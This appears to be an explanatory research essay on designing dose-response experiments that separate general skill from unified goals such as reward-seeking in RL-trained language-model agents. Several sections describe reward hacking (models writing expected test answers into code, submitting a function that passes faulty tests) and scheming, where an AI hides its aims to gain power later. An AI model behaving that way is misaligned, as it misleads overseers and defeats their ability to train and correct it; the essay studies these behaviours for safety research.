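# Telling general skill from a unified goal when agents are trained on more diverse environments

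## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models now rely heavily on this method and train each model in many settings, from code repositories to copies of commercial websites. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such settings in the following year. Models trained in a wider range of settings usually do better in ones they have never encountered. This improvement could mean that they have learned more general skills, but it could also mean that they have come to pursue one goal everywhere, such as a high score.

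In a hypothetical experiment, a laboratory trains four copies of the same language model on 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments respectively. It then tests all four on a set of environments that none of them trained on. The success rate rises from 30% for the copy trained on one environment to 63% for the copy trained on 64. The *diversity level* is the number of distinct training environments, and it plays the same role as the dose in a drug trial.

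*RLVE* (2025) found this kind of rise when it trained four language models on environment collections of different sizes, under an identical set-up. Every model did better on 50 held-out environments as its training collection grew.

The first explanation for the invented rise is skill. Training across 64 environments gave the fourth copy reason to learn habits that help almost anywhere, such as reading an error message before changing anything or checking a result before handing it in. These habits help it do better on an unfamiliar job. The kind of thing it aims at has not changed, and it still follows whatever cues each setting provides.

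The rival explanation is that the two copies have different aims. The copy trained in one environment learned to produce the particular thing that scored well there, which is often irrelevant in a new environment. The copy trained in 64 environments was trained on so many scoring rules that it developed a single aim, to score well by whatever rule applies. In a new environment, it works out the rule and then uses abilities that the first copy also had.

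Better aim and greater ability can produce the same rise in success rate. Suppose a copy succeeds only if it aims at the outcome the environment scores and is able to bring it about. Its success rate is then the share of attempts with the right aim, multiplied by its ability, meaning its success rate within those attempts. If every copy has the right aim 90% of the time and ability rises from 33% to 70%, overall success rises from 30% to 63%. The same rise occurs if every copy's ability stays at 70% while the share of attempts with the right aim goes from 43% to 90%. Many combinations of the two changes would also fit. Testing on more environments of the same sort would make the 30% and 63% estimates more precise, but it would not show how much of the rise came from aim and how much from ability.

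### Training by score

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory text on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary. The *agent* is whatever acts, and the *environment* is the world it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation of that world and picks an action, and it also receives a *reward*, a number that rates the state of things. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a language model the policy is the network with its current weights, the numerical settings that training changes. A run from start to finish is a trajectory, written τ, and the rewards along it add up to the return, R(τ). Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return,

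J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where the average runs over the trajectories that π produces.

OpenAI also describes maximising the return as the agent's goal. This is common shorthand, but taken literally it would settle the question of the invented experiment by definition. The formula describes what the training algorithm selects for. Whether the resulting policy is itself directed at reward is a separate empirical question. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed that it may not be. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead.

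The loop has the same form for language models. The model receives a written task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons, and makes an attempt. A process called a *grader* then gives the attempt a numerical score. The grader may be a set of software tests or a second language model with a list of criteria. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), for example, the model being trained made 16 attempts at each task, a language-model judge marked the final responses against expert-written criteria, and the training algorithm updated the weights to favour the better attempts.

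The phrase "64 environments" is imprecise because, according to Barber and Denain, the boundary between an environment and a task is somewhat fuzzy. An Excel clone may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. A workable definition of an environment is a task setting in which an agent acts and receives a score from a fixed rule. By this definition, the Excel clone is one environment as long as a single rule scores all its tasks.

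*Transfer* is performance on environments that were not used in training, so new tasks from a training environment do not measure it. Corecraft trained on 1,000 tasks, held out 150 from the same environment, and tested transfer separately on outside benchmarks. Its hypothesis was that realistic environments teach general skills and not just tricks that work in only one environment. A gain on the outside benchmarks is evidence against such tricks, but it does not show that the cause is general skill, since a goal that applied across environments would raise the same scores.

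### Capability and goal

*Capability*, or skill, is how well an agent can bring about an outcome when it is trying to. A *goal* is the outcome an agent's behaviour is directed at, and the evidence for it is what the agent chooses when outcomes compete. Neither definition requires an inner wish, a point *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes explicitly. The paper provisionally calls a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, gets it to perform the task well. It calls the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model already performs the matching task well without tuning.

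One of their agents shows the difference. It earned reward in a simulated landscape by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot demonstrated the order and the agent learned to copy it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they left the view alone and gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered competently round obstacles, but it used that skill to follow the partner and lost reward as it went.

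In training, following the partner had meant visiting the spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues note that several goals can be consistent with one pattern of behaviour, and only a situation in which those goals lead to different outcomes can narrow them down. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this logic in mazes. The researchers train agents to pursue objects of a certain colour and shape, then derive each agent's preferences from its behaviour in evaluation mazes.

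It is less clear that skill and goal are separate inside a trained network. Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* contrasts two possibilities. A clean system has something like a slot for the goal and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so training could change one without changing the other. In a messy system, behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics and impulses that nobody can easily sort into goals and abilities. Carlsmith's example is an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to raise money for charity. The advocate probably does the work worse than a colleague who loves it, because compassion makes it harder to handle the animals roughly. If trained models are messy, changing their goals will tend to change their skills to some degree. The experiment would then have to estimate how much each had changed, and the results might not clearly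 favour one story.

Detailed records of behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares the behaviour of models with 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that appeared together before training mostly still did afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83, and the researchers interpret their results to mean that training mainly changed how the models select and combine skills they already had. This fits the general skill explanation if selecting the right skill is itself a skill. But a new goal would also affect which skills the models select, and the correlation doesn't show whether their goal or their skill at selection changed.

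### One drive or many local responses

A *unified drive* is one goal that guides behaviour across many environments. A *local heuristic* is a learned response to features of a particular environment, with no goal shared across environments. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, gives the example of a pattern that makes an agent reach for trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. A large bundle of such responses can score as well in training as a unified drive. The essay's main reason to expect something more general is that a bundle does badly in situations where the agent has no tailored response. But it adds that developers may use only a handful of kinds of scoring rule, in which case one learned motivation for each kind would be enough.

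Skills can be general with no drive behind them. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reader replied that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalises very well too. Breadth of use, which is what transfer tests measure, is therefore poor evidence of a goal.

*Reward-seeking*, one possible form of unified drive, means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, apply the term only to models that represent the grader or the reward process and act on their beliefs about it. This excludes a model that has simply learned to do things that score well. They add that the tendency can depend on context. A model might go by what seems to satisfy users in ordinary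 chat but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Its drive would then be unified over one family of environments and absent from another, so any claim about a unified drive has to state which environments it covers.

Højmark and colleagues also explain why good behaviour in training does not show whether a model is a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intent.

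A unified drive need not be harmful. Following the user's instruction is also a unified drive, since it applies in every environment and picks out a different outcome in each. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, treat instruction-following as a goal that can be both broad and aligned, meaning that it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave. Opinions on reward-seeking are more mixed. A commenter on *Physics of RL* allows that a reward-seeker could behave well outside training if it aimed for what a good grader would reward there. Højmark and colleagues are less hopeful, because the approval that such a model tracks is undefined where no grader exists. Researchers who find a unified drive therefore still need to identify which one it is.

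The answer matters for forecasts of *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training as a way to gain power later, typically hiding its aims so that training leaves them intact. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability at about 25% for a model that is already coherently goal-directed, understands its own situation and has trained on diverse, long tasks. Arguments that broad training produces general goals often draw on transfer results. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a language model that was trained to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, as a sign that it had learned some representation of obedience. It may have, but a more general skill at working out what an instruction asks for would produce the same result. Transfer results alone therefore can't show that broad training produces general goals, though Ngo and colleagues also give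 other arguments, such as that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent.

### The order of work

To separate the two explanations, the experimenters first write down what each one predicts for every planned test, and drop or redesign any test on which the predictions agree. They then decide what kind of variety the extra environments should add, and build the training sets for the four diversity levels. Next they match the budgets so that the copy trained on 64 environments gets no more computing time or practice than the copy trained on one.

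The experimenters measure skill before they test goals. They tell or show each copy which outcome to pursue and record how often it succeeds, because a copy's failure to choose an outcome is weak evidence about its goals if it cannot reach that outcome. They then test goals with choices between outcomes that went together in training and with tasks that offer no reward. Finally, they check whether the choices shifted with the diversity of the training environments by more than the measured change in skill can explain.

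## What each explanation predicts

The skill explanation and the goal explanation each have two versions, so the experimenters need four sets of predictions. Diverse training could give an agent abilities that work almost anywhere, or so many narrow responses that one of them usually fits. If the agent has instead come to pursue one goal, that goal could be the one its developers intended or a high score.

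One coding task shows how the four explanations differ. A user asks for a function that sorts dates, but one of the automated tests contains a mistake, so a correct function fails it. The agent can read the tests and can either submit the correct function and lose a mark, or submit one that sorts some dates wrongly but passes every test.

Under *shared skill only*, the copy trained on 64 environments writes better code and notices the faulty test more often than the copy trained on one. Training has not changed which function it favours, so if the copy trained on one environment usually hands in the correct function, the copy trained on 64 does too.

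If the copy has learned a *larger stock of local heuristics*, its choice depends on which training environment the job resembles. If the job looks like one where editing code until every test passed earned a high score, the copy edits the code until every test passes. If it looks more like one with long written specifications and few tests, the copy follows the user's request. Rearranging the files could change its choice, even if the request and the test conflict in the same way.

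A copy with a *unified drive toward the intended goal* submits the correct function and makes the equivalent choice in environments unrelated to code. A copy with a *unified drive toward reward* submits whichever function it expects to score best. In this job, that is the faulty function, but it would submit the correct one if it expected an expert to grade the work by hand.

The table gives the expected change in each measurement as the number of training environments rises.

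| Explanation | Transfer | Goal-conflict choices | Behaviour without reward | Consistency of choices across environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill only | Rises | Favoured outcome stays the same, though the agent may choose it more reliably | Same aims as before, carried out more competently | No new common goal; fewer random errors |
| Larger stock of local heuristics | Rises most in environments that resemble a training environment | Vary with surface features; no common direction | Each response continues wherever its trigger is present | Low overall, higher among similar environments |
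| Unified drive toward the intended goal | Rises | Shift toward the intended outcome, even when it scores worse | Agent keeps pursuing the intended outcome | Rises: the intended outcome wins in most environments |
| Unified drive toward reward | Rises where the agent can work out the scoring rule | Shift toward whatever the agent believes the grader rewards | Effort falls or becomes unpredictable if the agent believes nobody is grading | Rises: the outcome believed to score best wins in most environments |

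Transfer rises in every row. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it rose more steeply with the number of environments than with the number of tasks, in runs that all used the same number of task-and-environment pairs and 1,000 training updates. The paper attributes this to each new environment forcing the agent to generalise across different situations, actions and kinds of feedback. This is a sensible account of how skill could grow, but an agent with a drive toward reward would benefit from the same variety, so the result fits all four explanations.

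Goal-conflict choices distinguish the two drives only if the agent believes that the intended outcome and the rewarded outcome differ. The same problem limits what extra training environments can do. When an agent has learned a stand-in for the intended goal, the standard fix is to add situations in which the stand-in and the goal call for different actions. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work on reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in the added situations too.

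Behaviour without reward is harder to interpret. A reward-seeker that wrongly believes it is being graded would keep working, just as an agent with the intended goal would. According to Højmark and colleagues, the written reasoning of current models suggests that these models do make mistakes about whether they are being graded. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which treat reward as an end in itself, from instrumental ones, which seek approval to protect some other objective. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy a grader that no longer supervises it. It might then pursue its other objective, and that behaviour could look purposeful.

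Tests of consistency have to span different environments, because an agent's choices can be orderly even after narrow training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the maze agents trained on just one or two goal objects and then faced unfamiliar pairs of objects. The researchers fitted a single score to each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would favour the higher-scoring one. They correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. These agents had coherent preferences within one kind of maze, which is much less than having a drive that holds across environments with little in common.

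The evidence on consistency in language models is still unclear. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. It calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a general motivation to perform well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one possible target of such a motivation, and that some similar targets are at least as plausible. These targets can be hard to tell apart. In the date-sorting job, a copy that cared only about passing tests would hand in the same faulty function as one that cared about reward.

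### How more environments could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical argument for expecting the reward drive to become more likely as training becomes more diverse. Its toy model treats training as a contest between two ways of working. In each attempt, the agent either reasons about how to obtain reward or does the task without such reasoning. Three quantities describe environment i:

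- pᵢ, the chance that the agent uses reward-seeking reasoning
- aᵢ, its average score when it does
- bᵢ, its average score when it does not, which the essay calls its local skill

The expected score is then

Rᵢ = pᵢ·aᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·bᵢ.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The essay writes each one as the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), of an underlying number that training can push up or down without limit: pᵢ = σ(xᵢ), aᵢ = σ(yᵢ) and bᵢ = σ(zᵢ). If training climbs the slope of the expected score, and each improvement partly carries over to other environments, the underlying numbers grow at these rates:

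dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · (aⱼ − bⱼ)

dyᵢ/dt = α · Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ · pⱼ · aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)

dzᵢ/dt = β · Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ · (1 − pⱼ) · bⱼ(1 − bⱼ)

In the equation for x, reward-seeking reasoning spreads where it scores better than the alternative and declines where it scores worse. In the equations for y and z, each skill improves in proportion to its use, so an agent that rarely reasons about reward gets little practice at it. The *learnabilities* α and β set how fast each skill improves with practice, compared with how fast the reasoning itself spreads. The *couplings* Xᵢⱼ, Yᵢⱼ and Zᵢⱼ give the share of each change in environment j that carries over to environment i.

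Suppose there is one environment, β is 1, and the agent reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. It scores 0.6 when it does and 0.3 when it does not. Then x grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003, while z grows at 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21. On this underlying scale, local skill grows 70 times as fast as the habit of reasoning about reward, so it will probably close the gap in scores before the habit becomes common.

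The essay describes two ways reward-seeking can still win in a single environment. It may start with a higher score while local skill improves slowly, or it may start with the same score and improve faster with practice.

Now suppose the agent trains on 64 copies of this environment. If reward-seeking reasoning transfers completely between them and local skill does not transfer at all, the growth rate of x rises 64-fold, to about 0.19, while the growth rate of z stays at 0.21. Adding environments has almost eliminated local skill's lead in growth rate, although reward-seeking has no greater advantage in any one environment than before.

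The essay defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Call it M, and call the starting chance of reward-seeking reasoning p₀. In the simplest case, where both the reasoning and the skill that goes with it transfer completely, the equations show how the two are related. As long as reward-seeking is rare, the number of environments and the chance p affect the course of training only through their product. An agent that starts with a tenth of the chance therefore needs about ten times as many environments to follow the same path:

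M ≈ K/p₀, or log M ≈ log K − log p₀,

where K depends on the starting skills and the learnabilities. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the plot of M against p₀ is a straight line that slopes down. The essay reports a nearly straight line in its own calculations. It found the same pattern in simulations where environments differed and transfer weakened as they became less alike. The slopes were similar for three different ways of spreading the environments out. The simulations rescaled each arrangement to make them comparable, so the absolute numbers of environments mean little.

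If a critical diversity M exists, reward-seeking would appear fairly suddenly in a dose-response experiment once the number of environments passed M. If M were 500, none of the four copies would show it, so a flat result from 1 to 64 environments would not count against the hypothesis. The essay suggests first training a model to use reward-seeking reasoning more often, which lowers M and makes the effect easier to find.

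### Assumptions and objections

The prediction mainly assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill, at least on average across environments, and that it transfers no worse than local skills do. If local skills transfer better, each added environment strengthens them more than it strengthens reward-seeking, so greater diversity can favour doing the task without thinking about reward.

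A commenter on *Physics of RL* remarked that arithmetic generalises widely without being reward-seeking, which bears on the second assumption. In the equations, arithmetic adds to b, the score without reward-seeking reasoning, and its couplings Zᵢⱼ are presumably high. The table calls a "local" skill with high couplings "shared skill". The same equations can therefore produce either explanation, depending on couplings that nobody has yet measured.

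The same commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for learning skills. If reward-seeking generalises very well, it could reach a given score with less learning than a separate skill for every environment would need, and training should then settle on it however rare it was at first. But if it depends on local skill in each environment, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. Another commenter thought it quite plausible that drives tied to a particular context would make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. These objections point in different directions, so the toy model could overstate or understate the effect of diversity.

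The essay lists several of its own unrealistic simplifications. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, adds up transfer from different environments linearly, and treats reward-seeking as a single quantity. It also assumes that practice at one way of working does not help the other, but an agent that learned to debug code without thinking about reward could presumably still debug while thinking about it. The essay notes that if local skill helped reward-seeking in this way, reward-seeking would be easier to reach.

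*Physics of RL* contains no empirical test, and its claim about diversity is a hypothesis. It proposes experiments on simple language models in which researchers would set or measure the skill gap, the learnabilities and the transfer between environments, then check whether training follows the equations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives limited theoretical support to the general picture. It also treats training as selection among reasoning strategies, and it derives growth close to a logistic curve over a limited range. However, the derivation uses a single training prompt and assumes that improvement transfers, so it cannot show that more environments favour one strategy over another.

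### When two drives score equally well

As the essay points out, the growth equations could describe any pattern of reasoning that helps in enough environments, including a habit of working out what the user wants. Greater diversity could therefore favour the intended goal in the same way it could favour reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards what the developer intended, both drives earn the same score, and the outcome may depend on which was more common before training.

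Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a version of this for a model that mixes several fixed patterns of behaviour. Pattern i has a weight wᵢ, the chance that the model uses it. Training adjusts an underlying number ηᵢ for each pattern, and the weights follow from these numbers:

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ), with dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R),

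where rᵢ is the pattern's average reward in training and R is the average for the whole mixture. Patterns that earn less than the best one fade away. If two patterns tie for the best reward, the one that began with more weight grows faster, and the ratio between them keeps increasing as long as some worse pattern remains.

Geodesic's post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* applies the same reasoning to motives. In its simulation, an aligned and a misaligned motive lead to success on the training tasks equally often, but only the aligned one still does so in new situations. Runs that start with different proportions of the two motives look identical throughout training but behave differently in new situations.

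The balance changes if the scores are unequal. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work solves 80% of the tasks and cheating always earns full reward. If a model rarely cheats at the start of training, it learns honest work first, but turns to cheating if training continues long enough. By the same logic, adding environments would favour the drive toward reward if their graders are exploitable, and would leave the two drives tied if their graders are accurate. Geodesic's simulations involve only one task, and the post lists training on several tasks as an open extension.

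An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how much this kind of selection can change a model's results while its ability stays roughly the same. They taught a small language model two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning on label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% the model scored before it learned the characters. Accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

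They then planted 20 characters, each of which answered three of six labels. Training on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those three and to zero on the others. Training on several labels produced no transfer here because the character that scored best refused everything else. The researchers built in these patterns deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce them. But it shows that a change in transfer can come almost entirely from which behaviour training selects.

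### How far skill alone can move a choice

It might seem that if training has improved only an agent's skill, its goal-conflict choices should not change at all. This is too strict, because a more skilful agent is better at acting on preferences it already has. An illustrative model shows how large the effect can be. Let the chance that an agent chooses outcome A over outcome B be

P(A) = σ(k·w),

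where k is its skill, a positive number, and w is its preference. A positive w means that the agent prefers A, a negative w means that it prefers B, and zero means that it is indifferent.

If w = 0, then k·w is zero at every level of skill, and the agent chooses A half the time. This is the only case in which capability alone predicts no change. If w = 0.5, an agent with k = 1 chooses A 62% of the time, since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. Raising k to 3 increases the rate to 82%, since σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, even though the goal hasn't changed. If w = −0.5, the same gain in skill lowers the rate from 38% to 18%.

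In general, the slope of the choice rate with respect to skill is

dP/dk = w · P(1 − P),

which always has the same sign as w. In this model, greater skill moves the rate further from 50% but never across it. If the copy trained on one environment chose A 38% of the time and the copy trained on 64 chose it 82% of the time, skill alone could not account for the reversal.

A shift that stays on one side of 50% is harder to interpret, because the choice rate depends only on the product of skill, k, and preference strength, w. An agent with k = 1 and w = 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time. If that rate rises to 82%, training could have tripled either k, to 3, or w, to 1.5. A companion skill test, in which the agent is told or shown which outcome to pursue, can distinguish these cases by estimating k separately. If the test showed that k had risen to 3 and the agent now chose A 95% of the time, skill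 would explain only the rise from 62% to 82%. The rest would require w to double, from 0.5 to about 1.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses a model of the same form. It sets the chance that a maze agent prefers object A to object B at σ(score A − score B), so the difference between the scores corresponds to k·w. It also records separately how often the agent reached neither object. Otherwise, failures to reach A could be mistaken for evidence about the agent's preferences.

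The σ(k·w) model assumes that one measure of skill applies equally to both outcomes. Suppose instead that an agent values A at 1 and B at 0.6, but can reach A in only 40% of attempts and B in 90%. Going for A is worth 0.40 on average and going for B is worth 0.54, so the agent goes for B. After more training, it can reach A in 90% of attempts and B in 95%. Going for A is now worth 0.90 and going for B is worth 0.57, so the agent switches to A although its values haven't changed. A reversal is therefore good evidence of a new goal only if the two outcomes were about equally easy to reach at every diversity level.

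## Choosing what to vary when training becomes more diverse

Researchers can make training more diverse by adding new layouts of a familiar task, tasks that need new skills, new interfaces, or new reward rules. All four can improve transfer, but only some of them can lead training to favour one goal over another. If the copy trained on 64 environments has more of all four, researchers cannot tell which one caused a change in its goals.

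Collections of training environments often mix these kinds of variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) sorts methods for expanding training by whether they add trajectories, tasks or environments, and some methods add more than one of these at once. AutoEnv, one of the collections the paper lists, combines text with two- and three-dimensional views, and all-or-nothing rewards with graded ones.

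### Which kinds of variety bear on goals

New layouts usually leave the rewarded outcome unchanged. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a maze task where training randomises the layout, the size, the background textures and the position of the target, but the target is always a yellow line. In the test, the agent can go to a yellow gem or a red line. Training on thousands of different mazes gives the agent practice at reaching yellow lines, but no information about whether it should pursue the colour or the shape.

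Varying layouts can affect which goal an agent learns when the layouts separate two outcomes that otherwise coincide. In CoinRun, agents learned to run right because the coin was always at the far right. Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions during training, and an agent whose training coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) controls this variety directly by mixing mazes that have cheese in the corner with a set share of mazes where it may lie elsewhere. Methods that adaptively choose training mazes increased the share that separated the cheese from the corner, and in some cases this prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal. For questions about goals, the share of mazes that separate the two matters more than the total number of mazes.

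New skills, such as unlocking doors, make an agent more capable without changing what it is rewarded for. New interfaces usually do the same. The exception to check for is a running score displayed in the same corner of the screen in every environment, which gives the agent the same thing to pursue in all of them.

New reward rules can directly affect an agent's goals if they reward different outcomes. An agent rewarded for red crosses in one environment and blue rings in another cannot do well in both by pursuing red crosses. It could learn a separate response for each environment, or a broader goal that covers both, such as following instructions or scoring well. Replacing an all-or-nothing score with partial credit for the same outcome changes how the agent learns, but gives it no reason to pursue a different outcome.

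### Varying skills and reward rules separately

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of varying skills from the effect of varying reward rules. Suppose researchers build 16 types of maze that need different skills, such as finding keys or avoiding moving obstacles, and choose 16 objects that can serve as the target. They train four agents, one for each combination of one or many maze types and one or many targets. Layouts are always random, so no agent can memorise a map. Every maze contains several objects and a sign that shows which one earns the reward. For single-target agents, the sign always shows the same object.

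All four agents then take two tests. The first measures how often they reach a familiar target in an unfamiliar type of maze, with no other object present. The second puts two objects in a familiar type of maze: a new one, which the sign shows, and an old one that all four agents earned reward for reaching in training. The results below are invented.

| Training set | What it shows | Success in a new maze type | Goes to the new object on the sign |
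|---|---|---|---|
| One maze type, one target | The baseline | 40% | 10% |
| Many maze types, one target | Whether practising more skills changes goals by itself | 70% | 12% |
| One maze type, many targets | Whether more reward rules change goals when the skills needed stay similar | 42% | 70% |
| Many maze types, many targets | Whether the two kinds of variety have an extra effect together | 72% | 74% |

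In this example, adding maze types raises success by 30 percentage points, whether the agent has one target or many, but barely affects which object the agent chooses. Adding targets raises success by only 2 points, but it raises the share of choices that follow the sign by about 60. An experiment with only the top and bottom rows would show success rising by 32 points and sign-following by 64, but not which kind of variety caused either increase.

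The agents with many targets appear to have learned a goal broader than any one object. They may be following the sign or pursuing reward. The two always agreed in training, so only a goal-conflict test can distinguish them. The agents with one target may have ignored the new object because they never needed to read the sign. A companion skill test would have to rule this out before the difference in behavior could be attributed to different goals.

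Earlier maze experiments cover parts of this design. *Colour versus Shape* is a precedent for training on many mazes with one target, and it trained 100 agents from different random seeds in a simplified version of the task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used a new maze for every episode and also varied the target. It trained 12 agents on a single target and gave another 96 a second stage of training, usually with a different target.

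Agents trained on more distinct colours and shapes pursued more objects, and the preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second. This looks more like a growing collection of preferences than a drive to pursue whatever earns reward. But nothing in the mazes indicated which object would earn reward, so such a drive would have had little to guide it. The agents trained in two stages also trained for twice as long, 6 million steps instead of 3 million, and each agent had only one random seed. Neither study crosses several maze types with several targets.

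### RLVE's experiment on the number of environments

*RLVE* found that its four models did better on held-out environments as their training collections grew. It used a suite of 400 environments, which are programs that generate reasoning problems, such as multiplying two integers or completing a Sudoku grid, and score the answers. The researchers randomly set aside 50 environments for testing and chose 256 of the remaining 350 for training. Within the 256, they formed collections of 1, 4 and 16, each containing the smaller ones.

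The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The collection of 4 added division, sorting and a number game. The collection of 16 added a dozen more varied problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph and satisfying a logical formula.

The researchers trained each of four models separately on every collection. One was a base model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three had 1.5 billion parameters and differed in their earlier reasoning training. The researchers tested the models on 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out environment. Because a single environment can generate unlimited problems, they conclude that more data alone would not have produced the improvement.

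The test measures only skill, because the models never have to choose between what a problem asks for and something else that would score higher. The design also adds skills and reward rules at the same time, because every environment has its own scoring program. This is like moving from the top row of the two-by-two table to the bottom row.

*Agent-World* (2026) extends the range to 1,978 environments, in which models practise using software tools. The average score across four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. Gains were smaller beyond 500 environments.

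### More environments or different ones

RLVE used a single chain of nested collections, so both the number of environments and their content changed at each step. Graph problems first appear in the collection of 16. If a model learns something from them that it does not learn from arithmetic and sorting, one or two of the twelve added environments could account for most of the improvement from 4 to 16. A chain that began with graph problems might have produced a different curve.

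Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give an example of how much the choice of environment can matter. They trained language models on five text environments, which were online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid world (BabyAI). A model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.3 on WebShop after training on TextCraft alone. Further training on one more environment raised its WebShop score to 42.0 when that environment was ALFWorld and to 39.2 when it was SearchQA, but lowered it to 23.0 when it was BabyAI.

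Larger collections can also fail to help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeated the nested design with environments that present tasks as images, and found that performance fluctuated as the number of environments grew. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 17.6% of single-step tasks from held-out environments after training on 170 environments. It solved 17.9% after training on a roughly random set of 30, and 21.0% after training on a set of 30 that the researchers selected to cover many abilities with little redundancy or conflict.

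Each of these runs used 7,680 training samples, or 256 per environment in the sets of 30 and about 45 in the set of 170. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may have needed more training. The result therefore shows that the choice of environments matters at a fixed size, but it is weaker evidence that large collections are unhelpful in themselves.

The remedy is to draw several random collections of environments at each diversity level. Researchers can shuffle the full list, train a separate model on the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments, and repeat this with, say, five different shuffles. The average across shuffles at each level estimates the effect of the number of environments, and the spread among collections of the same size shows how much their content matters. Each collection counts as one observation, however many test problems its model attempts.

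*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on the full set of 85. Performance on unseen tool-use tasks rose with each increase. But it drew only one subset of each size, so the results don't show how much performance varies between subsets of the same size.

Repeated draws are informative only if the pool is much larger than the largest collection. Two random sets of 256 environments from a pool of 350 would share about 187 on average (256 × 256 / 350), so they would probably give similar results even if the choice of environments mattered a lot. Two sets of 64 from the same pool would share only about 12.

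### Training environments that resemble the test

A larger collection of training environments is also more likely to include one that closely resembles a test environment. If a pool of 350 contains one close match, a random collection of 16 has a 4.6% chance of including it, and a random collection of 256 has a 73% chance. Transfer would then rise with the number of environments even if each one taught only a narrow skill.

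RLVE's collections contain pairs of similar tasks that could have this effect. One held-out environment is a skyscraper puzzle, and the largest training collection, with 256 environments, includes a variant called SkyscraperSumPuzzle. Another held-out environment asks for a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the same collection includes a task about counting such trees. The smaller collections include neither of these similar tasks. The effect on the average may be modest: if three of the 50 test environments closely resembled training environments and each gained 30 points as a result, overall accuracy would rise by 1.8 points. Looser similarities are harder to count and could add more.

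Xi and colleagues report a large effect of this kind. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, which they attribute to both environments involving search. The trained model had learned to search for key details, while the original tended to paste the whole instruction into the search bar. This skill is useful, but one such pair of similar environments in a large collection could make transfer across the collection look more general than it is.

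Researchers can check for this by setting aside whole families of related environments before drawing any training collections. They can also report results separately for test environments with and without a close relative in training. In a related approach, *EnvScaler* (2026) trains a model on subsets of environments grouped by similarity and compares the results on one benchmark.

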